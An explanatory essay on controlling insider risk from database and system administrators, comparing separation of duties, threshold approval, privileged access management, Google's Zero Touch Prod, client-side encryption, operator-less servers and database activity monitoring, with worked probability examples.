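Sullivan enforced the access rules for the data he stole from Certegy, and Sharp helped Ubiquiti investigate his own intrusion. Separation of duties is meant to prevent this by dividing a task so that no one person can both do something and conceal it. Oracle's security guidelines for Database Vault define it more loosely, as giving each user only the privileges his tasks require. A DBA whose tasks include maintaining the audit log could meet Oracle's definition and still be able to erase the records of his own actions.

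An organisation can divide administrators' duties in three ways. It can stop administrators from reading the data they manage, give someone else control of the log, or require a second person to approve a sensitive act before it takes effect. Informix, Oracle's Database Vault and a research design from Purdue University each focus on a different one.

### Informix and control of the log

Informix divides control of the audit log among several people. According to the current guide from HCL, which sells Informix, a server administrator configures, tunes and maintains the database server. A security officer decides which actions the log records for each user. An audit analyst switches auditing on, reads the log and decides whether it records everything the other two do. A server administrator who wanted to read a customer's row without being recorded would normally need the security officer's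 help, and the analyst might still notice.

The security officer could stop the log from covering a chosen user, so HCL tells customers to audit everything the officer does with the audit tool. The analyst is harder to watch. HCL recommends auditing how the analyst handles the log's output, but the analyst also reviews those entries. A company would need a second analyst or an outside auditor to check the first analyst.

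Informix is less effective at keeping these people away from the data. *Compliance* (2008), a blog post by an Informix specialist, says that server administrators cannot read the databases' contents. HCL, however, wants that role to go to someone with permission to view all the data on the server, and the analyst needs the same permission. The blog post partly explains the discrepancy by noting that, in the usual arrangement, server administrators could in theory read the database's files through the operating system, although they would need deep technical knowledge to understand them. The blogger therefore prefers a stricter arrangement, in which server administrators need another account to add storage.

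The split is also optional. By default, one group of users holds all three roles, so a company that keeps the default has no separation of duties.

### Database Vault and access to the data

Oracle's *Project Lockdown*, a series of security articles, concedes that Oracle's database traditionally did not separate running a database from reading its contents. It adds that most compliance rules require this separation and that Oracle announced new tools for it in 2006.

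In Database Vault, a security administrator draws a boundary, called a realm, around an application's tables. When a user queries those tables, the database checks both the user's ordinary privileges and whether the user is authorized for the realm. A DBA with the right to read any table passes the first check but fails the second. A separate account manager creates users, so the DBA cannot create a new account that might be authorized for the realm.

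A white paper by Oracle (2015) lists 29 routine tasks. About half, including starting the database and most performance tuning, need no extra authorisation under Database Vault. Others need authorisation but not access to the data. A DBA can check how the database would execute a slow query on a protected table without seeing any rows, and can rebuild the table's indexes if the security administrator has put them in a realm of their own. This supports Wheatman's view that administrators rarely need to see the data. Backups are an exception because they require access to the operating system and a powerful database login. Oracle advises customers to encrypt the backups.

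The security administrator is a weak point here too. In an early Database Vault guide, for Oracle 9i, Oracle stated that holders of this role could not add themselves to a realm. In its current guidelines, Oracle says they can, so a company that gives the role to its senior DBA gives that person the same job Sullivan had.

The barrier also has to stay in place. In an undated post, an engineer on Oracle's A-Team writes that many DBAs expect Database Vault to break their scripts and slow their work. He says he has often seen companies fail to deploy it, or deploy it badly and then quietly disable it. He gives no count, but an Oracle employee has little reason to exaggerate this. He also notes that the product protects no application data until the customer creates realms.

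His remedy is to give the new security roles back to the database's most powerful account at first, and remove them once staff have changed how they work. In his tests, that account still could not query protected tables directly, but it could switch the protection off or admit a new user. He therefore insists on an immediate alert whenever anyone changes a realm, and during this first phase the company depends on somebody reading those alerts. He has often seen the product disabled, so some companies will probably never reach the later phases.

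### Requiring several administrators to sign

Kamra's doctoral thesis at Purdue, *Mechanisms for database intrusion detection and response* (2010), describes a system that responds to suspicious queries according to stored policies, for instance by disconnecting the user. The thesis assumes that a malicious DBA has every privilege in the database. Such a DBA could rewrite the policy that would have caught him. A digital signature on each policy would reveal the change, but a DBA who could find the signing key could sign the new version as well.

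Kamra's answer is to split the key so that any k of n administrators can sign together and fewer than k cannot. Suppose k is 3 and n is 5. The database generates a private key d and chooses a random curve that passes through it:

p(x) = d + a₁x + a₂x²

Administrator 1 receives p(1) as his share, administrator 2 receives p(2), and so on. The actual scheme uses modular arithmetic. It takes three points to determine the curve and therefore d. The database then discards d and keeps each share encrypted under its holder's password.

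When an administrator writes a policy, the database uses his share of the signing key to make a partial signature on it. The policy takes effect only after two colleagues approve it the same way. The database combines the three partial signatures into one ordinary signature without reassembling the key. If a DBA later edits the policy directly, the signature no longer matches, and the database detects the mismatch at its next check. Suspending or dropping a policy also takes three people, and a signed count of the policies shows whether anyone has deleted one.

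*JTAM* (Kamra and Bertino, 2010), a one-page summary of the Joint Threshold Administration Model, extends the scheme to creating users and granting permissions. The model blocks unapproved requests made through the proper commands, but it can only detect changes that a DBA makes by bypassing those commands.

The scheme still requires trusting the software that creates and splits the key, and the outside body that certifies the matching public key. Kamra also expects one of the DBAs to register the others and assign their first passwords. If two of the others never changed their passwords, that DBA could supply all three signatures alone.

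JTAM does not stop a DBA from reading a customer's row, because reading changes nothing that anyone has signed. The equivalent for reading is threshold decryption, in which several trustees must cooperate to decrypt a record. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) proposes it for a different purpose, collecting people's signatures in secret. Threshold decryption might suit a bank's stored backups, but it would not suit the live database, because clerks need readable records all day and cannot wait for several trustees each time.

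### How much a second person helps

Suppose a company has 20 administrators, and each has a 1% chance of being willing to misuse his access, independently of the others. The chance that none is willing is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so the chance that at least one is willing is about 18%. The chance that exactly one is willing is 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹, or about 16.5%, which leaves about 1.7% for two or more.

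If any one administrator can misuse the data alone, the company's risk is 18%. The risk falls to 1.7% if misuse takes two willing people, and to about 0.1% if it takes three. These figures may understate the benefit, because willing administrators also have to find each other, and sounding out a colleague is risky.

The 1% figure is invented, and the benefit depends heavily on it. If each administrator had a 0.1% chance of being willing, a second person would cut the risk by a factor of about 100.

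Having fewer administrators also helps. If there are 5 instead of 20, and each still has a 1% chance of being willing, the chance that at least one is willing is about 4.9%, and the chance that at least two are is about 0.1%.

### When the second person is not independent

A lone wrongdoer does not need a willing accomplice if an honest colleague approves his request under pressure, because of a plausible story or out of a habit of approving everything. The table keeps the 20 administrators at 1% each and varies the chance that a lone wrongdoer gets such approval.

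| Chance of obtaining an honest colleague's approval | Chance that misuse can go ahead |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | About 10% |
| 100% | About 18% |

If approval becomes routine, the company is near the bottom of the table. The second signature then adds another name to the record but prevents very little.

Careful colleagues may not be enough if the wrongdoer can choose whom to ask. Suppose each of his 19 colleagues has only a 5% chance of approving a bad request. If he can ask them all, the chance that at least one approves is about 62%, and the chance that misuse can go ahead rises to about 12%. If the first refusal alerts the security team and ends the attempt, the chance that misuse can go ahead is about 2.5%. A company that uses two-person approval should therefore report refusals as well as approvals.

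Pressure from a manager is harder to guard against. Suppose that a manager can order any of the 20 to sign, and that he too has a 1% chance of being willing to misuse the data. The risk with two signatures rises from 1.7% to about 2.7%. With three signatures it rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, and adding more signatures from his staff could not bring it below 1%.

An Oracle Database Vault manual includes a tutorial on two-person integrity, in which the database checks that a second user, called "patch_boss" in the example, is logged in before it lets the first proceed. The boss might be logged in but not paying attention, and if the boss wants the data, a subordinate may find it hard to refuse. Friends and relatives are not independent either. At Opexus, one twin looked up a complainant's password because the other asked for it.

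Approvals are more likely to become routine when there are many of them, because somebody who approves forty requests a day probably can't read each one properly. Companies can limit this by requiring a second person's approval only for rare and serious acts, such as changing an audit policy or exporting a whole table. They can also automate some of the checking. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) describes PALÆMON, a system in which a board must approve every change to a security policy. Some board members can delegate their approval to programs that analyse the source code. A program applies the same test to every request, but it will miss any problem its author did not think of.

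A company could estimate where it stands in the table by submitting a few harmless but improper requests each year and counting how many its approvers let through.

### Small teams, emergencies and the operating system

Many organisations have too few people to divide duties. Oracle's 2015 paper says that most customers have a small number of DBAs and cannot afford dedicated security staff, but that Database Vault helps even a company with one DBA. In its current guidelines, Oracle says that separate accounts for separate duties matter more to auditors than how many people hold them. This is only partly convincing, because although separate accounts make the log easier to read and limit the damage if a thief steals one password, a DBA who holds all of them can still do everything he could before. A small company would do better to give the log to somebody outside the team, such as an external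 auditor, though that person may need help to understand it.

Requiring too many administrators to act together is risky in an emergency, because some may be unreachable. Suppose five administrators each have an independent 60% chance of being reachable at night. The chance of reaching at least three is about 68%, so a rule that requires three would fail nearly a third of the time. If the rule requires only two, the chance is about 91%. Kamra sets the number required, k, below the total, n, so that one absent colleague cannot block everything. Oracle advises customers to write temporary and emergency access into the rules in advance. It also warns that a company that loses every account with the security administrator's role can no longer change or disable Database Vault's controls unless it restores the database to an earlier date. Oracle therefore recommends a backup account, which the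 company must also guard.

The operating-system administrator can bypass most of these divisions. Oracle says that Database Vault does not protect against someone with full control of the operating system, and HCL says that such a person can act as a privileged user even when Informix's roles are separate. The Informix blogger argues that a DBA has to prove to auditors that he cannot do harm without leaving a trace, and that the system administrator is someone else's problem. That is a fair defence for the DBA, but the company still has to protect itself against the system administrator.

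Lane (2011), in *Segregating DBA And Admin Duties*, argues that system administrators' job is to keep the machines running, which does not entitle them to look inside the database. Encrypting the database files helps enforce this by making them unreadable to an administrator browsing the disk, but only partly, because the administrator can also log in as the account that owns the database software. In the 2003 newsgroup thread, quarkman proposed separating DBAs from system administrators, but then somebody must watch the system administrators too.

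### When the leaders are the risk

All these designs depend on whoever assigns the roles wanting the division to work. An organisation's leaders choose the security officer and the audit analyst, and they can replace either, give both jobs to one person, or decide not to divide the duties at all. With Informix, the person who installs the software decides whether to separate the roles, and that person normally works for those leaders. An ordinary administrator would find it hard to refuse a request from above for accounts exempt from logging, like the one Berulis alleged.

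Requiring more signatures does not solve this if all the signers answer to the same person, but it creates more witnesses, and one of them may go to a regulator or a journalist. Peasland said that somebody always has to be trusted, and that that person might be the president of the company.

An outsider with a veto offers better protection. In PALÆMON, a board member can hold a veto, so a firm that supplies data can use a seat on the board to block any change that would leak it. A bank could similarly give its regulator or an external auditor a veto over changes to its audit policy, or a copy of the log that the bank cannot alter. Even then, the bank's leaders could move the data to a system that the outsider does not oversee and has no way of discovering.

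## Does controlling or removing administrators' access close the gap?

Dividing duties still leaves most administrators with permanent access to their own part of the system, but an organisation can also restrict the access itself. A milder approach lets administrators keep their powers but requires them to connect through a system that opens and records each connection. The strictest approach is to build servers that nobody can log in to.

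### One session through a PAM system

Privileged access management (PAM) systems hold administrators' credentials, grant temporary access and record the session. In *Privileged Account Management for the Financial Services Sector*, Waltermire, Conroy and colleagues (2018) describe three such systems that they built for NIST in a laboratory from commercial products. Suppose the bank installs one like the first and adds an approval step, and a DBA then has to repair a damaged table of customer records.

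| Step | What happens | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The DBA logs in to the PAM system with his own name, his password and a one-time code from his phone, and asks for the database | Who asked, for what and when |
| Approval | A second person approves the request | The approver's name, and a reason if the bank requires one |
| Connection | The PAM system takes the password of a privileged account from its vault and logs in for the DBA, who never sees it | A link between the DBA and the account |
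| Work | His commands and the database's replies pass through a proxy, a go-between that can record them | A recording for later replay, if the bank has switched recording on |
| Expiry | The session ends when he closes it or when it reaches a limit, say four hours, and the PAM system changes the password | The end of the session and the change of password |
| Review | The logs go to a separate monitoring system, which raises alerts on chosen events | The alerts, and the notes of anyone who follows them up |

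The connection step records who is connected to a shared account. In an example from the guide, a marketing manager posts a damaging message from the company's Twitter account, expecting to get away with it because at least four colleagues have used the same password. If everyone has to reach the account through the PAM system, the system's log shows who was connected when the message was posted.

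A recording of the DBA's screen also includes any customer records he looked at, which the native database audit may not show. The bank then has to guard its recordings as carefully as the database, because they hold some of the same data.

The expiry of access rights matters most when people leave. Under just-in-time access, an administrator has no special rights until somebody grants them for a particular task. With that system, the account that Opexus overlooked would have been much less useful to Muneeb Akhter.

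The second laboratory system has no shared accounts. It raises the rights of the administrator's own account for a set time, and the administrator then connects directly to the server. A stolen password is less useful because the account normally has no special rights. But the session does not pass through a proxy, so the server has to log the activity itself. For a database, this again means relying on the native audit, which the DBA may control. The laboratory also ran a monitoring program on the administrator's workstation, but that helps only if the administrator works from that workstation.

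All three systems passed their tests, which checked, for example, that a system refused connections outside the policy and could replay a session. Waltermire and colleagues note that this was not a red-team exercise, in which testers attack a system as an intruder would. The tests are therefore reasonable evidence that the features work, but very little evidence about how the systems would perform against a determined administrator. The second system's pass on a test for hiding the server's password from the user is also hard to interpret, because its users log in to the server with their own passwords. By July 2022, NIST had stopped work on the draft by Waltermire and colleagues.

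### What a PAM system misses

A PAM system records only the sessions it opens. If a DBA has another way into the database, the PAM log has no entry for what he does there, just as the application-level audit trail had none. The guide's example is an account created on a single server, outside the company's central directory. The PAM system can search for privileged accounts automatically, but it will find this one only if the search covers local accounts.

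Service accounts are harder to manage because applications need to log in at any hour without a person present. A PAM system can supply passwords to applications too, but somebody has to adapt each one, and until then its old password stays in use. Login keys that administrators copied to their own machines years ago also keep working until somebody replaces them. The bank can reduce all these risks by making the database refuse administrative connections that do not come from the PAM system, although the system administrator who maintains that rule can also relax it.

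Recordings are useful only if somebody looks at them. If the bank's 20 administrators each open one two-hour session on each of 220 working days, they produce 8,800 hours of recordings a year. Watching them all at normal speed would take more than five people, each watching for 1,600 hours a year. The bank would instead rely on alerts and replay a session only after something had gone wrong. Alerts work for events that somebody has thought of in advance. Some products also learn each user's habits and flag departures from them, but Waltermire and colleagues left this feature out because their laboratory had too little activity to learn from. It would probably be difficult to use with DBAs, because their job includes running unusual queries at unusual hours.

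The PAM system also has administrators, who might change a policy, take a password from the vault or alter the logs. The guide recommends limiting each component to one or two administrators or requiring several people to act together, and requiring two people to open the vault. It also suggests using a second PAM system to control access to the first, but the second system's administrators would pose the same problem. The laboratory design encrypted log entries on their way to the monitoring system but stored them there unencrypted. The guide acknowledges that an intruder who reached the stored entries could change or delete them, although it claims elsewhere that the design can create an unalterable audit trail.

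Finally, every PAM system needs break-glass access, which is emergency access that skips normal approval. Without it, a PAM failure during an outage would lock out the people who could repair both. Using this access is meant to raise an alarm, because otherwise it is a back door. In the guide, a senior administrator can take any credential from the vault even when the user directory is down, and managers may keep emergency passwords on paper in a safe. The laboratory confirmed that the right emergency credential worked and a wrong one did not, but it did not test whether anybody received an alarm.

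PAM can still be useful despite these limits. Waltermire and colleagues write that restricting administrators to what their role requires will not prevent insider attacks but can reduce the damage.

### The Treasury breach

A system that can open connections to many machines is also an attractive target. BeyondTrust, an American access management company, sells a cloud service called Remote Support, which support staff use to connect to other people's computers. Like a password vault, it sits centrally between privileged staff and the machines they work on.

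In December 2024 intruders used this service to get into the US Treasury. The Hacker News' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025) reports BeyondTrust's finding that the intruders first exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's application to reach part of BeyondTrust's cloud systems. There they obtained a key to the separate cloud account that ran Remote Support, and they used it to reset passwords on 17 customers' copies of the service.

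The U.S. Treasury Department (2024) told the Senate that the intruders had overridden the service's security, connected to staff workstations and read unclassified documents. Tom's Hardware reported in *Chinese hackers infiltrated US Treasury Secretary's PC* that they had access to more than 400 computers and opened fewer than 50 files on then-Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen's computer. They also collected usernames and passwords, but did not reach email or classified systems. Fortune's (2025) sources said the intruders seemed to have taken whatever was on the drives they could reach. The Treasury attributed the attack to a Chinese state-backed group.

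The breach was discovered on 5 December, and BeyondTrust told the Treasury three days later. The Treasury said detailed logs helped its response, but its letter does not suggest that those logs first revealed the breach. The intruders worked outside normal office hours to avoid detection, according to American Banker. BeyondTrust also gave logs to the affected customers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The company whose service the intruders had taken over therefore held part of the evidence about who had connected to a customer's machines.

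The attackers were outsiders, but a BeyondTrust employee with the same key could presumably have reached the same customers. Even a customer that monitored its own administrators perfectly would have had no control over who held the key.

In February 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting another flaw, which let them run commands without logging in, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Urges Immediate BeyondTrust Update to Patch RCE Vulnerability Following Active Exploitation* (2026). It affected BeyondTrust's Remote Support and its product for administrators, Privileged Remote Access. That July, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in BeyondTrust Products* (2026) listed four more flaws in the same two products, with severity scores from 7.5 to 9.9 out of 10. This is one vendor's record, and it does not show that companies would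 be safer if their administrators kept their own passwords. But it suggests that the PAM system should be among the systems a company watches most closely, and that the company should store that system's log elsewhere.

### Google's attempt to remove the direct path

A PAM system still gives the DBA a session in which he can type almost anything. Google decided that most of its engineers should not have such a session. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a conference talk by two Google engineers, describes the rule that every change to the systems that serve users must come from automation, pass a software check beforehand, or go through an audited break-glass mechanism.

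Their main concern was accidents, such as a command typed into the wrong window, though they also considered a malicious engineer or a thief with an engineer's credentials. They assumed that a service needs 14 engineers to cover emergencies and that each has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage. Under these assumptions, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 1.4% for one service, but about 75% for 100 services with 1,400 engineers. This difference explains why a very large company might find it worthwhile to replace direct access when a small one would not.

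Google replaced much of this access with what it calls safe proxies. An engineer sends a command to the proxy instead of the server. The proxy logs the command and checks whether policy allows the engineer to run it. If the command is risky, the proxy waits for a second person's approval. It then runs the command and returns the result. In a case study of the design, Google explains that it set its servers to refuse direct administrative connections except in break-glass situations. A PAM system also needs this restriction for its record to be complete.

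According to Czapiński and Wolafka, the proxy also limits the scope and rate of queries on users' data, which prevents anyone from copying the data at scale. Under such limits, an approved DBA at Certegy could still have looked up a customer, but taking 8.4 million records would have been much harder.

Some tasks still need broader rights. Google (2024) describes a just-in-time arrangement in which an engineer may be eligible for a powerful role without holding it. To use the role, the engineer must give a reason and get a colleague's approval, and the grant typically lasts less than a day. For sufficiently sensitive services, the reason must refer to an ongoing emergency.

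Google says grants for its most sensitive roles are rare enough for a security team to review each one afterwards, though it does not publish the number. The review is also meant to identify the missing tool that made the grant necessary, so that engineers will not need another grant next time. Rarity may be the biggest advantage of this design over PAM. If the bank could cut its 4,400 sessions a year to 20 emergency grants, one person could read every transcript, which would answer Kazimierczyk's objection.

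#### What the published figures show

Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of outages. Its engineers set criteria for which outages counted, read a sample of internal reports on past outages, and extrapolated to the rest. Czapiński and Wolafka apply the 13% to outages "in scope", while Google applies it to all the outages it evaluated, so it is unclear which outages the percentage covers. Czapiński and Wolafka also say that avoiding outages saved well over the cost of adopting the system, but they give no figures.

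People at Google made these estimates about their own project after the fact, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked them. The estimates also concern outages, and Google has published no comparable figure for how much misuse by staff the design prevented or how often an engineer acted without leaving a record.

#### What it costs, and whom Google now trusts

Google lists several drawbacks of the proxies. They need maintenance, a proxy can fail and block everyone, its policies can contain mistakes, and an attacker could try to take it over. The proxy runs each request with the rights of the person who made it, rather than powerful rights of its own, so it should be a less valuable target than a password vault. Some engineers also resisted losing their direct connections.

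Debugging is the hardest thing to replace, because engineers sometimes need to look around inside a machine before they know what is wrong, and no list of approved commands can cover that completely. If no existing procedure fits, a colleague can approve an unlisted command. A few teams that work on low-level systems can still log in to machines, with a second person's approval and a complete transcript of the session.

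The proxies also need a fallback. In the 2019 talk, an engineer who could not reach the approval service might act alone after giving a reason, which would probably alert the security team. If the proxy itself was down, the engineer could ask for temporary membership of the old groups with direct access. If another service it depended on was down, the proxy might store its logs locally until the problem ended. These fallbacks keep the work going but weaken the independent record during an emergency, when people have the most freedom to act.

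By 2024 Google required approval even for emergency access to its most critical services, with one exception in case it locked itself out of its own systems. One person can then log in alone, using keys that Google stores offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and the system logs a complete transcript. Google does not say who can retrieve the keys, how many people that involves, or how often anyone has used them.

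An engineer who cannot log in to a server might still write a program that reads the data and have the server run it. Google therefore checks that important programs were built from source code that a colleague has reviewed, and that nobody altered them before they run. This moves much of the trust from the people who run the machines to those who write, review and build the software. Google accepts that some programs will always run without this check, because the check slows down early development and experiments, and keeps those programs on separate machines.

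Google first recorded and analysed what engineers typed after logging in, but concluded that this detection was "inherently reactive" and that people could evade it. Google has a commercial interest in describing its security favourably, but this conclusion counts against its earlier approach. It also gives reason to doubt that PAM recordings alone would be enough.

### When the cloud provider's staff have access

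A bank that rents its database from a cloud provider has a second set of administrators, whom it did not hire and cannot supervise. Some providers let customers see or approve some of these people's access. Google's Access Transparency gives customers log entries when Google staff access their content, with a reason, such as a support request. With Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, a Microsoft engineer who needs to see a customer's data to solve a problem must first get the customer's approval, and the access then lasts for a limited time.

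The bank gets a record that the provider's individual engineers do not control, which is valuable against an engineer acting alone. But the provider still writes the record, and a customer cannot easily tell whether an entry is missing. Microsoft also makes exceptions to Customer Lockbox, including for some emergencies and legal demands for data. Repairs may also have to wait until somebody at the bank answers the request.

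Neither product covers the bank's own DBAs. The bank has to keep a separate record of them and be able to match the two.

### Encrypting data under keys that the DBA does not have

Ordinary encryption of a database's files does little to stop a DBA from reading the data, because the database decrypts it when he runs a query. If the data is instead encrypted before it reaches the database, and the keys are kept elsewhere, the DBA can still run any query, but a customer's name comes back as meaningless characters. The missing log entry then matters much less, because he has learned little from the read.

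CryptDB, a research system that a group at MIT presented in 2011, showed how a database could still be useful under these conditions. A proxy between the application and the database holds the keys and rewrites each query. If a clerk searches for the name Jones, the proxy encrypts "Jones" and the database looks for that encrypted value. This works only if a name always encrypts to the same value. Other forms of encryption let the database sort values or add them up. The group measured a 26% drop in throughput on a standard set of business transactions.

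Searchable encryption reveals patterns in the data. Suppose a hospital encrypts the diagnosis in each patient's record this way, and a DBA sees that one encrypted value appears in 30% of the records. If he knows from public statistics that only one diagnosis is that common, he can probably work out what the value means without a key. In 2015 Naveed, Kamara and Wright tried attacks of this kind on real hospital data and recovered a good deal of it. CryptDB's designers replied that sensitive columns like these should have had stronger encryption. That is fair, but stronger encryption limits what the database can do with the column.

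Microsoft's Always Encrypted, introduced with SQL Server 2016, is based on a similar idea. It encrypts data in software on the application's side, and the customer can give the keys to security staff instead of DBAs. Its searchable form allows only exact matches. To search for part of a name or a range of salaries, the customer needs a later version that decrypts data inside a protected area of the server's memory.

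Repairs also become harder. A DBA can still rebuild a damaged table from a backup, but he cannot look at a customer's address to see whether it is wrong, so someone with the key has to help. He can still delete everything, so encryption would not have protected the databases at Opexus. The company must instead trust the people who hold the keys and the administrators of the application, which has to handle readable data. If the company keeps its keys in a separate system that logs their use, it gains an independent record of who asked for them. But an application may fetch a key once and then use it for thousands of records, so that log would reveal little about which customers' data somebody read.

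### Servers without an operator login

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, designed its Nitro System so that no AWS staff can log in to the machines that run customers' programs or read the memory those programs use. Operators can use only a limited set of commands, which AWS says it checks and logs, and none of them gives access to customers' data. AWS engaged the security firm NCC Group to review the design, and in 2023 the firm reported no gaps that would undermine these claims. This is better evidence than Google offers for Zero Touch Prod, because outsiders examined the design. However, a design review cannot show that every machine in AWS's data centres follows the design, or that future versions of the software will.

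Apple lets more people check the design of Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in 2024 to handle requests to its AI features that are too demanding for a phone. The servers have no remote login for administrators, and the only log entries that can leave them are of kinds Apple has specified in advance. Restricting the logs protects users' privacy, because a detailed log of their requests would itself be a copy of private data. Apple publishes the server software for researchers to inspect and records each release in a public log. A user's phone will send a request only to a server that can prove it is running a release from that log.

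Apple's engineers therefore cannot add a quick diagnostic tool to a misbehaving server. They have to reproduce the fault elsewhere or publish a new release, which takes longer. Users must instead trust the people who write and sign the releases, and those who make the chips that prove which release a server is running. A dishonest signer could still approve harmful software, but would have to leave it where outside researchers could find it. The protection depends on how many researchers look and how carefully they check.

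Both designs keep out the company that operates the machines, but they don't restrict its customers' own administrators. If the bank moved its database to a Nitro machine, Amazon's staff could not read the bank customer's row, but the bank's DBA could still log in to the database and query it as before.

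## What does database activity monitoring see, and what does it miss?

The bank still needs a record of its DBAs' queries, preferably one that does not depend on the database's native audit log, which the DBAs often control. Database activity monitoring (DAM) tools work outside that log. They capture the statements that people and programs send to the database and analyse them for signs of misuse.

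### How the tools collect statements

A network tap copies traffic bound for the database and sends the copy to the DAM tool. An inline proxy is part of the route, so it can block statements as well as record them. An agent runs on the database server and captures statements as they arrive. Many tools also collect the database's native audit records and store them with the captured data.

Oracle (2026) describes these methods in its technical report on Audit Vault and Database Firewall, its DAM product. The proxy is common in cloud systems, where customers have little control over the network. Copying the traffic is more common in a company's own data centre when the company does not need to block anything, which only the proxy can do. Oracle's agent, the "host monitor", is for places where neither of these methods is practical.

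Database activity monitoring (DAM) used network taps before it used agents. Imperva's *How the Evolution of Agents has Been Essential for Modern Database Security*, a DAM vendor's account, explains that traffic to a company's databases has no single point of inspection, so taps became unmanageable as databases multiplied. In *Understanding and Selecting DSP* (2012), Adrian Lane, an analyst at the research firm Securosis, gives a more important reason that agents became dominant: network monitoring could not watch administrators.

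### One statement from capture to alert

Suppose the bank installs a product like Oracle's, and a DBA queries a customer's row from his workstation. The tool captures the statement on the network and parses it into parts such as the operation (a read) and the table. It then applies a policy in four stages.

1. The policy checks the connection: the network address, the user's name on his own computer, the program and the database account. A service account that connects from a DBA's workstation would stand out here.
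2. It checks the structure of the statement, mainly to catch outsiders who smuggle commands into the database through a web form.
3. It checks which tables the statement uses and what it does to them. A rule about DBAs reading the customer table would apply here.
4. It passes, logs or blocks whatever the earlier stages have not dealt with. Oracle calls this the anomaly stage, but it is simply a default.

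If the policy requires logging the statement, the tool sends it to a separate server, which stores it in an encrypted repository. That server can raise an alert for a single event or for a pattern, such as more than ten failed logins from one address in a minute.

Oracle divides the people who run this server into auditors and administrators. Auditors set the monitoring policy and read the results, while administrators keep the system running and cannot see the audit data. The product also records what both groups do in it. If the bank's DBAs hold neither role, the bank has an independent record of the query. Somebody still has to ask the DBA whether he had a good reason to look at that customer, because the record does not show it.

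### Where each method has gaps

The table shows what each method would normally capture.

| Activity | Network tap | Inline proxy | Agent on the server | Collected native audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the database server itself | No | No | Usually, depending on the product | Yes, if the audit policy covers it |
| Encrypted connection | Only if the tool can decrypt it | Only if the proxy can decrypt it | Usually | Yes, if the audit policy covers it |
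| Statements inside a stored procedure | Only the call | Only the call | Often only the call | Yes, if the audit policy covers them |
| Backup read on another machine | No | No | No | At most the making of the backup |
| Person behind a shared service account | Only if the application passes on the name | Same | Same | Same |

The first row matters most for watching administrators. A DBA working on the server sends nothing across the network, so a tap has nothing to copy. Lane (2008), in *Database Activity Monitoring & Event Collection Options*, calls this a fundamental failing, because companies almost always need to monitor privileged users. Agents can capture this local activity, but not all of them do. Oracle's agent has captured local connections only since version 20.13, and Lane warned in 2012 that some agents listened only to network traffic and so missed local connections.

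In 2008, Lane did not consider encryption a serious limit, because few companies encrypted traffic to their databases. Many more do now. WWT's *What is Database Activity Monitoring*, a reseller's guide, says a tap may miss encrypted traffic unless the company arranges to decrypt it. An agent can usually read the statement after the server has decrypted it.

Network capture records a call to a stored procedure, which is a program kept inside the database, but not the statements the procedure then runs. It also misses jobs that the database starts on its own schedule, because they produce no network traffic. Oracle says that network monitoring alone does not resolve synonyms and some views, which let a statement refer to a table by another name. The native database audit handles these better, because the engine must identify the table in order to open it.

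No monitoring method fully covers copies of a database. *Auditing Data Access Without Bringing Your Database To Its Knees* (Spradlin and Brocklehurst, 2006) lists bulk copying, backups and replication among the ways to get data out without an ordinary query. According to *Accelerate your Database Activity Monitoring readiness* (2020), Oracle's guide for Indian banks, Oracle databases record by default the backups and restores that customers make with Oracle's own backup tool. Those records don't show who reads the copy elsewhere. If somebody restores the copy as a working database, the bank has to monitor that database too. Oracle's product could find a forgotten test copy by comparing a network scan with its list of monitored databases, provided the copy was running during the scan.

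DAM does not solve the problem of shared service accounts either. It captures the name of the account, but the application has to supply the name of the clerk using it. Even when the clerk is identified, the queries may reveal little, because an application can send hundreds of them to fill in one generic form. By 2012 some vendors were therefore selling agents that also read events in the application itself, such as SAP transactions.

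A monitoring tool can also miss activity it should capture. When a network tap drops or misreads traffic, the activity goes unrecorded and nothing shows that an entry is missing. Some agents instead read the database engine's memory at short intervals. They can capture work inside stored procedures, but on a busy server they may miss statements that finish between readings.

### How independent the record is

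Vendors have sold DAM largely on its independence from the DBA. In 2006 conference slides, Spradlin and Brocklehurst of Embarcadero, which sold network auditing, promised to "log everything" without slowing the database and to take the audit trail out of the control of the people it covered. Gartner recommended DAM because it did not rely on the native database audit and so could compensate where a company had not divided its administrators' duties. Wheatman, also writing for Gartner, acknowledged that administrators who connect directly or work at the server's console can bypass standard monitoring.

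Practitioners accepted that the monitoring was independent but questioned how much it covered. Chuvakin (2007), a specialist in logs, credited network capture with "guaranteed role separation", but noted that it did not monitor local access or work with encryption. He wrote that database logs could cover all access. In *Software vs. Appliance*, a Securosis post, Lane (2011) called the common sales claim that a product did not require agents technically correct but deliberately misleading, because in practice every product used agents to capture all the important events. He also wrote that no vendor could credibly claim to have no impact on the database.

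The two sides were mostly describing different methods. A tap can be independent of both the DBA and the system administrator, but it misses local work. An agent captures that work but runs on a machine that the system administrator controls. Imperva's *Agentless is a DAM Better Option for Securing Cloud Data* says that agents make monitoring independent of the DBA. This is fair if somebody else runs the server. But the system administrator installs, updates and restarts the agent, and can also stop it, so it provides little independence when the same person is also the DBA. The DAM server could raise an alarm whenever an agent stops reporting, but ordinary maintenance would set off the same alarm.

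Oracle combines native audit with network capture. If someone compares the two records, this should help against a DBA who narrows the audit policy, because a statement might then appear in the network record but not in the native one.

DAM also does not log everything, as was promised. Grushka-Cohen, Biller and colleagues (2019) write in *Diversifying Database Activity Monitoring with Bandits* that databases can handle hundreds of thousands of transactions a second, more than DAM systems can process and log. People therefore write policies by hand to select which transactions to keep. Several of the authors worked for IBM, which sells a DAM product, so they had little reason to exaggerate this limit. DAM logs are therefore incomplete, like those of the native database audit. But at a well-organised bank, security staff write the DAM policy, and the DBAs cannot change it.

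### How many alerts are false

Suppose the bank's database receives ten million statements a day, and the DAM tool wrongly flags one in 10,000 of them, or 1,000 a day. If each false alert takes five minutes to check, the bank needs more than ten people checking them full-time. If one statement a month is real misuse and the tool always catches it, the bank gets 30,000 false alerts for each true one in a 30-day month.

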